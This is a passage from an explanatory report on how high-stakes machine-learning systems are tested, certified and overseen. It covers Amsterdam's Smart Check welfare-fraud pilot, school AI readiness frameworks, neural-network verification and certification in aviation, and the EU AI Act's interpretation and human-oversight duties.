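Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a version of the additive model from the pneumonia study. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

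The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label differently. Ghebreab, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would repeat the caseworkers' errors.

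Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out four ways to judge whether the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
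| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, while other applicants fared worse on the other three measures. The measures conflict because, as in the dispute over COMPAS, the groups had different underlying rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data needed investigating, compared with about 60% of the others.

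The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A model that wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 people in both groups would have met this standard exactly. But 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 403 of every 1,000 others, so an applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 26% chance of a false flag if Dutch and 34% if not.

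In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nobody could have seen these disparities in the model's 15 curves, because nationality and gender were not inputs. The city found them by comparing errors across groups, which it could also have done with a black-box model.

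It ran the same test on its caseworkers, a comparison agencies rarely make. The caseworkers were biased too, but they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the past

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 45 of whom warranted investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The overall rate is 105 of 200, or 52.5%. To give both groups this rate, the team would count each Western case that warranted investigation as 1.17 cases and each non-Western one as 0.875. Among the cases that did not warrant investigation, it would count each Western case as 0.86 and each non-Western one as 1.19. Nationality is then no longer correlated with the outcome in the weighted records, so an input that happens to reveal it is less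 useful for predicting the outcome.

On the test applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between the two groups' false discovery rates grew. The model also identified applications worth investigating 20% more accurately than caseworkers did, according to the city's internal tests. It had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting made that worse. The city did not notice because it had not checked results for parents.

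Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. Testing every combination of five yes-or-no characteristics would require the city to compare 32 groups.

### Who approved and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. Under the human checks described in the entry, one employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third, from another department, would make the final decision. Staff received instructions and training to guard against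 automation bias.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, disagreed with the reviewers. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They reduced the number of inputs and dropped age in response to its criticism, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city's summary on Open Research Amsterdam calls the council's contribution "valuable input", although the council had advised the city to stop.

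The 3% somewhat understates what the city was looking for, since Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could lead to debt. But the council's argument did not depend on the model being inaccurate, so the city could not have answered it with better test results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the idea, because its members feared another scandal. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it.

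### The pilot

The pilot lasted about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city wanted to know whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did.

It failed on both. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

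According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on records in which more than half the cases needed investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 120 people, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 66 women and 54 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

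The pilot was too small to prove or rule out bias, and de Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

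Readability did have some value. The city released several versions of the model, and journalists used them to see how it would score an invented applicant. But data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so for the most important tests, Lighthouse Reports sent its code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and sent back totals. Anyone who audits a system this way must trust the agency's totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

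### Going back to caseworkers

When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

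Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that nobody can measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so agencies train models on records of whom officials investigated and caught. According to the report, the model then singles people out because they resemble those earlier cases, and neither bias corrections nor a human check changes that. Amsterdam's experience fits much of this argument. Caseworkers also judge people by resemblance, but they can act on more specific evidence too, such as a bank statement that contradicts the application form.

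The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism takes a similar view. In May 2026 it urged the government to halt data-driven profiling until safeguards were in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible, wants the government to show first that profiling works and does not discriminate. He suggests random checks as an alternative and says research has found them at least as effective.

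Random checks would be fairer in one respect, since every applicant would face the same chance of an investigation. But Amsterdam's figures make the claim about effectiveness harder to accept. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 100 random checks will find about three cases of fraud, while up to half of the investigations that caseworkers start find some kind of problem. Random checks would still help a city estimate how common fraud is and learn about the people whom caseworkers never suspect.

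### Two school tools that stalled

Smart Check failed in live use, whereas the two projects described in *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) have struggled to get beyond small pilots. Legara, Jose and Martinez work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education. They leave out identifying details, but the projects belong to a large national school system, evidently that of the Philippines.

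One tool estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected data on one school visit and had an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took more than six additional months, because the team had to negotiate access with each school and fit its visits into the school year. About a dozen schools have used the tool. Before it can be used more widely, the tool needs photographs from a wider range of children, somewhere to refer the children it identifies, and a legal basis for sharing data related to their health.

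The other tool analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they may fall behind. It replaced an earlier project abandoned for lack of data. Internal reviewers allowed a limited pilot but set conditions for anything larger. They wanted the team to compare the tool with existing screening, restrict who could see a child's risk score, and prevent staff from using stigmatising labels. They also required consent, limits on how long the school system kept recordings, and a plan for continuing the project when its leaders changed.

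Legara and colleagues conclude that both tools were technically promising and that institutional problems held them back. They give no accuracy figures, so readers cannot check whether the tools were technically promising. The photograph tool's training data also covered too few kinds of school, and nobody has tested the tool on the children it is meant for, which is a technical problem as well as an institutional one.

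### Five dimensions of readiness

From the two projects, they derived five dimensions for judging whether an institution is ready to use a particular system:

| Dimension | What to look for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A known route to approval, trained operators, and a rollout that fits the daily work and the calendar | A finished system waits for a signature or misses the start of the school year |
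| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represent the people concerned, with rules for access, sharing and deletion | A model that looked good in development stalls because data on the wider population are missing |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers with the power to override, and somewhere to refer people | Review exists only on paper, and harmful outputs reach people |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The system decays when the project's funding ends |
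| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent, and a way to contest results | Lawyers delay, narrow or suspend the project |

None of the five requires teachers to understand how the model produced the output they use. A teacher who learns that a child may have trouble reading needs to know which specialist to call, and an explanation of the score doesn't help if the district has no specialist.

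The dimensions also affect one another. The photograph team had to settle the legal basis for sharing data before it could collect a representative sample. In the speech project, rules on consent and data retention determined which staff could see the scores, which shaped how they could refer children.

A team assesses the institution on the five dimensions before a pilot and again before each expansion, and places it in one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for wider use. Some shortfalls stop a project altogether. For example, the system should not run if nobody has established that schools may legally share the data. Other shortfalls limit the project's size, so a school system that has trained only a few operators might run a pilot with extra safeguards. Still others require only monitoring during the rollout.

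The framework has no score or cut-off for deciding which kind of shortfall an institution faces, so two teams assessing the same shortage of reviewers could disagree about whether to approve a pilot. Legara and colleagues acknowledge that two projects can't justify universal thresholds, and that independent teams need to try the framework in other countries and fields. They were also insiders who chose the dimensions after seeing what had delayed their own projects, so the dimensions naturally explain those delays well.

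Amsterdam is a useful outside test of the framework. The city had approvals, a pilot budget, legal assessments, and trained staff with the power to override. It would probably have done badly on data, because its training cases came only from people already under investigation, and that might have been enough to warn it about the threshold. But the framework deliberately leaves out public trust and political support, on the grounds that a project team cannot readily act on them. Amsterdam's claimants rejected the project more than a year before the pilot, and when the results were poor, a politician had to decide whether the project could continue.

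### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The five dimensions are meant for use before wider rollout, which assumes that people can say by then what the system needs. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on a Brazilian government project in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*. The project team was building a model to sort citizens' policy proposals by theme on a national platform that has collected more than 60,000 of them. A sorting error does far less harm than a false accusation of fraud, but the project shows in unusual detail how an agency works out what it wants.

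The researchers went through 43 notebooks, meeting notes and other records from 15 months of work and interviewed six people. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, and found that the team had formally recorded only 38 of them, or 40%:

| Kind | Recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | 13 | 21 |
| Qualities and limits, such as the hardware it must run on | 6 | 12 |
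| When to accept a result | 13 | 23 |
| How to assess the system | 6 | 22 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 0 | 17 |

Many requirements became clear only when people saw something concrete. After seeing a table of results, a government director asked why each proposal had just one label when most touched several policies. The team developed the model on graphics processors, then found that the government's servers had none. The product team expected three categories for each proposal, each with its own score, but received one category with three scores.

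Various people worked on a list of themes, but someone rejected it as not what the agency wanted. The team finally adapted an official government vocabulary. The director thought it was only the best one available and complained that it used the language of officials rather than citizens. Nobody set how accurate the model had to be, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had checked whether the managers it was meant for found it useful.

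The lead researcher was an engineer on the team who interviewed his colleagues and did most of the analysis. Another researcher might have divided the same records into 80 or 120 requirements, so the 40% is approximate. The complete absence of written success criteria is less likely to be a result of how he counted.

### What can be settled in advance

If a regulator demands a list of every condition before a project starts, the list will therefore be incomplete. The Brazilian team could not have listed a server problem it had not yet encountered, and Amsterdam did not know that its correction for nationality would make things worse for parents. Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a field to each experiment's report for any requirement the experiment revealed.

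But an agency can decide before the experiments what would count as success, who will judge it and who can stop the project. Amsterdam chose its two questions before the pilot, and when the answers were bad, an official with the authority to stop the project did so against the team's wishes. The Brazilian project had no written standard for success. Ferreira and colleagues recommend agreeing early on a threshold, which experts would test by reviewing a sample of results, and on a plan for evaluating the system in use.

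An agency could combine the two by using Legara's stages. It would fix its success criteria at the start and add newly discovered conditions before each expansion. It would also need a rule against loosening the original criteria, because otherwise it could lower the standard whenever a pilot went badly.

When an agency learns in stages, some people are also subject to the system before anyone knows everything that can go wrong. Amsterdam avoided this at first by re-investigating old applications without consequences for the applicants. The reweighted model looked fair on those applications, and its new bias appeared only in the live pilot. An agency that wants to know how such a system behaves in practice will eventually have to try it on real applicants. The Participation Council thought that a fraud rate of 3% did not justify such a trial.

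## Neural networks in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators leave developers much less room to discover requirements in live use. Before software is used on passenger flights, its developer must specify what it has to do and show that it does that and nothing else. Neural networks are hard to certify this way, and regulators have so far allowed them mainly where a mistake would do little harm.

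### From requirement to line of code

Suppose a developer builds a conventional low-altitude alarm. The developer starts from a general requirement that the aircraft must warn the crew before flying too low, turns it into a detailed requirement, such as sounding the alarm within one second of the aircraft dropping below 500 feet, and then writes the code. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Testers check that the software meets every requirement and that their tests have run every part of the code.

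The amount of evidence depends on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Tests alone could not provide enough evidence at the highest levels. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying t hours without one is e^(−λt). That chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3, so a developer needs about 3 ÷ λ failure-free hours to rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence. Guidance for large airliners gives these approximate limits:

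| Level | Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years to accumulate 3 billion flight hours. A trial on the scale of the Swedish breast screening study would be far too small, so regulators also examine how the developer designed the software.

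Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights back to requirements as they can with conventional code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wrote in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. But nobody chose a network's weights to meet particular requirements, so a reviewer can see which numbers a weight multiplies but can't say which requirement it serves.

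Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either. In ordinary software, an untested branch may hide an error. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that a network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run all of its code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, are engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such systems approved.

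Aviation already had something close to an interpretability requirement for the people who design and certify software. Pilots have never had to read an autopilot's code, but the FAA expects them to understand the autopilot's modes, how it normally operates and how it can malfunction.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, belongs to the ACAS X family, in which risk models developed through machine learning replace the older hand-designed logic. Its developers calculated in advance what an aircraft should do in a huge number of possible encounters and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for the computers that regulators have approved for aircraft.

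Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. Each network covers one combination of the last two quantities and takes the other five as inputs. It has 300 neurons in six layers and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

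Unusually, the researchers could compare a network with the right answer for every entry in the table. But an aircraft's exact position usually falls between entries, and nobody could test every point between them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called a solver to prove statements about all the points in a region at once.

### A proof on two neurons

Take a network with one input, x, the distance to another aircraft in thousands of feet. It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

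h₁ = max(0, 2x − 4)  h₂ = max(0, x + 1)  y = h₂ − h₁

Here y is the score for "clear of conflict". Suppose the score for "turn left" is always 1. To prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is between 1,000 and 3,000 feet away, the developer must show that y is above 1 for every x from 1 to 3.

The simplest method is to pass the whole interval through the network. As x goes from 1 to 3, 2x − 4 goes from −2 to 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2. h₂ is between 2 and 4. These ranges put y between 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 0 = 4. Because 0 is below 1, this attempt is inconclusive.

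The network never actually gives 0, though. For that, h₂ would have to be 2, which happens only at x = 1, while h₁ was also 2, which happens only at x = 3. The developer can get an exact answer by splitting the interval at x = 2, where the first neuron starts to give a positive result:

- From 1 to 2, h₁ is zero, so y = x + 1, which is between 2 and 3.
- From 2 to 3, y = (x + 1) − (2x − 4) = 5 − x, which is also between 2 and 3.

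So y is never below 2. That proves the statement for every distance in the range, including all those that nobody tested.

Splitting works because each neuron has only two states, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to such proofs.

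Katz's solver avoids most of the splitting. It looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the statement is false. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver first solves the linear part, temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, splitting a neuron into its two states only if repairs aren't enough. If it finds a counterexample, the developer learns which encounter the network gets wrong. If it rules out every possibility, it has proved the statement.

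### What Katz and colleagues proved

One of the statements was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* defined this situation as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The solver proved the statement for all 42 networks the team tried it on.

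The solver did not prove every property it was given. One property required a network to output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", and the solver found an input for which the network output neither. The solver ran out of time before settling another property, that a network would never advise a strong turn when vertical separation was large.

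Formal verification provides a different kind of evidence from reading a model or testing its results. It lets the developer be sure of one fact about the network for every input in a region, without anyone having to understand how the network works.

The regions can be small, however. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. Good advice is most useful well before then, when the aircraft are farther apart than the proof covers, so the developer would need further proofs for longer distances.

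A proof also holds only for the numbers that reach the network. If a faulty sensor puts the other aircraft three miles farther away than it is, the network may advise "clear of conflict", which is correct for the reported position but wrong for the real one. Developers can partly address small sensor errors, though not one of three miles, by proving that the advice stays the same throughout a region of inputs. *DeepSafe* (2017) used Katz's solver to look for such regions around groups of similar inputs.

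The statement being proved may be wrong or incomplete. The pneumonia researchers might have found the flaw in their model by using a solver to check whether asthma ever lowered the predicted risk, but someone would have had to think of asthma first. Each ACAS Xu statement also covers only one piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on many pieces of advice in sequence, the wind and how quickly each aircraft turns.

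Katz's solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle produce a false proof. The network on the aircraft may also differ slightly from the one the solver examined, because developers usually train networks on powerful computers and then convert them for smaller ones.

*Conv-Reluplex* extends the method to convolutional networks, which developers often use for images. The hardest part for cameras is writing the statement to be proved. An engineer can define "straight ahead" for ACAS Xu with a few numbers, but nobody can list the combinations of pixels that show a helicopter.

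### Europe's approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to replace the broken chain with a different set of evidence. In a concept paper from March 2024, EASA first classifies a system by how much authority it has:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The system informs or advises; a person decides and acts |
| 2, teaming | The system can choose and carry out actions; a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
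| 3A, advanced automation | The system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts with no person involved |

This classification is separate from the design assurance level. A system that only gives advice is at Level 1, but bad advice about a collision could still be catastrophic.

The developer then defines the conditions in which the whole system may operate, and separately those for the part that contains the network. EASA calls the second set the operational design domain. For a camera system that detects other aircraft, the developer might limit the network to daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and heights between 1,000 and 10,000 feet. If the aircraft also flies at night, the system must work without the network after dark.

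The definition also determines which data the developer must collect. If it distinguishes four kinds of light, five ranges of visibility, six kinds of terrain and ten types of aircraft, there are 1,200 combinations. A set of 60,000 images would average 50 per combination, but might contain none of a glider against snow at dusk. Deriving a precise domain for the network from the system's operating conditions is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for offering only limited guidance on it.

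Instead of tracing each line of code, EASA uses "learning assurance", which is meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer documents where the data came from, checks the labels, and keeps training and test data separate. The developer also estimates how much worse the network might perform on new inputs, and tests how it responds to noise and unusual conditions. The developer then freezes the network and shows that converting it for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. A reviewer who finds an odd result can trace it to a particular version of the data and training run, but not to a requirement for an individual weight.

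### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA considers explainability a key property for any safety-related AI system, but its definition is weaker than the strong form of the interpretability requirement. It defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with a level of detail and timing suited to the person.

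Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed account of how the system works internally so they can find the conditions in which the network performs badly, detect bias in the data and work out what went wrong in an accident. They have weeks or months to study this account, and EASA wants the system to record data in flight for them.

EASA wants explanations in flight to help pilots anticipate the system and understand its actions. When a system advises a left turn, the pilot might benefit from seeing the other aircraft's position and speed on a display, which could show that the system has mistaken a bird for an aircraft. A list of the neurons that contributed most to the advice would only take time away from flying, and the pilot may have only a few seconds to act. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects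 extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk, so even in Europe a developer doesn't always have to explain that logic in full.

EASA also wants explanations to build pilots' trust. This aim is doubtful, because explanations in the experiments made people follow a model even when it was wrong. The FAA avoids the word "trust" when discussing AI. It also objects to treating AI as a copilot, because pilots might expect it to fail as a person would, or try to reason with it.

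### A monitor and a backup

Engineers can address the remaining risk by pairing the network with a simple monitor and a backup, both of which they can write and certify in the ordinary way. The monitor checks that the network's inputs are within its operating domain and that the network's outputs are within fixed limits. If either check fails, the monitor switches control to the backup.

Suppose a network flies a drone that must stay above 200 feet, and the backup can lose up to 150 feet while it levels off. The monitor must then switch to the backup by 350 feet. Engineers can prove this from the drone's physical limits without knowing the network's weights. But if they set the switching height much higher to be safe, the monitor will often interrupt a network that was flying well.

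The FAA lists questions a developer would have to answer about such a design: How do we know the monitor is correct? How confident can we be the backup is safe? If the backup is safe, why not use it all the time? The last question has a good answer for the drone, because the backup can only level off, while the network can complete a delivery.

Monitoring works less well for perception. A monitor can detect that a camera image is too dark, but it can't reliably detect that the network has missed an aircraft. If a simple program could do that, the developer wouldn't need the network. Detecting unfamiliar images is also difficult, because each pixel in a picture of fog may have a normal brightness. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* examined both kinds of monitoring for a system that detects air traffic by camera. If the monitor is also a neural network, the developer has to certify both networks.

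EASA does not let developers lower the assurance level of individual items inside the part of the system that contains the network, so a developer can't add a monitor there and then hold the network to a lower standard.

### The rules since 2025

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. It covers systems at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA presents it as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025), will apply the general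 rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper that covers Level 3 systems, which have more authority than those at lower levels, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

Regulators and companies also need a detailed technical standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on one, ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

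The delay is a problem for EASA, which wants the standard to support its rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a deeper objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA would rather have developers measure the network's precision, its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how it behaves outside its intended domain. The objection is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the table of test hours shows why measurements alone could not justify using a network at level A.

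The FAA has not proposed general rules of its own. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours learning from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones, and expects existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training. By contrast, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* proposes additional requirements because the existing specifications for light aircraft do not adequately cover machine learning.

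### Approved so far

Collins Aerospace took one of the FAA's low-risk projects through the first stage. Its network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then formally agreed on how Collins could use this evidence to show that the network meets existing regulations. The agreement gives other developers a precedent, but it does not itself certify a product.

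Other approvals have been slow. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for PilotEye, a camera system that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Ryan described cockpit systems that developers were still demonstrating. One of them, from Kairós Aeroespacial, compares options for the crew and is meant to let them trace its reasoning.

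Regulators' positions differ by the kind of system:

| Kind of learned system | Position |
|---|---|
| Risk models worked out in advance, as in ACAS X | Part of the latest collision-avoidance standards |
| Fixed network giving low-risk advice, level D | FAA has agreed on a way for Collins to show compliance |
| Fixed network trained on labelled examples, level C or D | EASA will consider applications |
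| Fixed network trained on unlabelled data | EASA will consider applications only at level D |
| Any network at level A or B | EASA will not accept it for now |
| System that keeps learning in flight | FAA treats it as a subject for research |

The ACAS Xu networks were prototypes, and avoiding collisions is a much more critical task than recommending a cruising altitude. In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for fixed networks in highly critical roles might be possible within three to five years. It expected systems that keep learning in flight to take longer because, unlike fixed networks, they change after they are tested.

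## The European Union's legal duty of interpretation and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets conditions for machine-learning systems in banking, welfare, education, hiring, policing and medicine. It probably comes closer than any other major law to making interpretability a condition of high-stakes use, because it requires that the people who use a system be able to interpret its output. But a person can interpret an output without understanding how the model produced it. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the requirement until at least December 2027.

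### Which systems count as high-risk

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside body's approval under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the examples of scoring exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Annex III also covers eligibility for welfare and various uses in policing, border control and the courts.

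If the systems in the earlier cases were all in use in the EU, the Act would probably treat them as follows:

| System | Route | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score used to refuse a loan | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Amsterdam's welfare check | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk score used at sentencing | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Breast screening software | Annex I, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
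| Neural network on an airliner | Annex I, but under aviation law | When aviation rules include them |

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents by type. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The company that supplies the system assesses the risk itself, and must document the assessment and register the system. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, but the company has an interest in finding its system exempt, as did the American agencies that removed the high-impact label from their own systems around the time of a deadline.

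The Act calls the company that develops or sells a system the provider, and the institution that uses it the deployer.

### Interpreting the output

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the amended law, a provider must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and correct instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate, any foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people.

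Two other items are compulsory only "where applicable": the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output. On a lenient reading, a provider can omit the first item if its model's output can't be explained. A hospital could then still interpret a sepsis score correctly if the instructions stated that one in four patients with that score develops sepsis, and that nobody has tested the system on children. With that information, a nurse could know when to distrust the score without knowing how the model calculated it.

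Recital 72 of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, gives some support to a stricter reading. Under it, providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work and what their strengths and limitations are. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a duty by itself. The phrase "how the system works" could also mean anything from the main inputs, which a provider can describe in a paragraph, to the full calculation.

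### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the abilities that a provider must make possible for the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understanding its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remaining aware of automation bias
- correctly interpreting the output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available
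- deciding not to use the system, or overriding or reversing its output
- stopping it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The second item requires only that an overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias. A person can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer, as people often did in the experiments on biased and mistaken models. The third item can also be met with a black box, since the overseer can use a table of past error rates if that is the only tool available.

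The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the institution to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the institution has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

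"Authority" and "support" may be the most useful words in that article. A caseworker with the power to override a score may never do so if each override requires a written justification and following the score requires none. McClune (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them, and objects that nobody specifies who this person is or how anyone will enforce the duty. The objection about enforcement goes a little too far, since authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. But inspectors can check whether an overseer has a training certificate much more easily than they can check whether that overseer would have noticed an error. Neither article requires the provider or the deployer to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

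The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a list of names. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. How much the second check helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 of the 100. If the same lookalikes fool them, both could confirm the same 20. Governments can drop the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

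### Duties to the affected person

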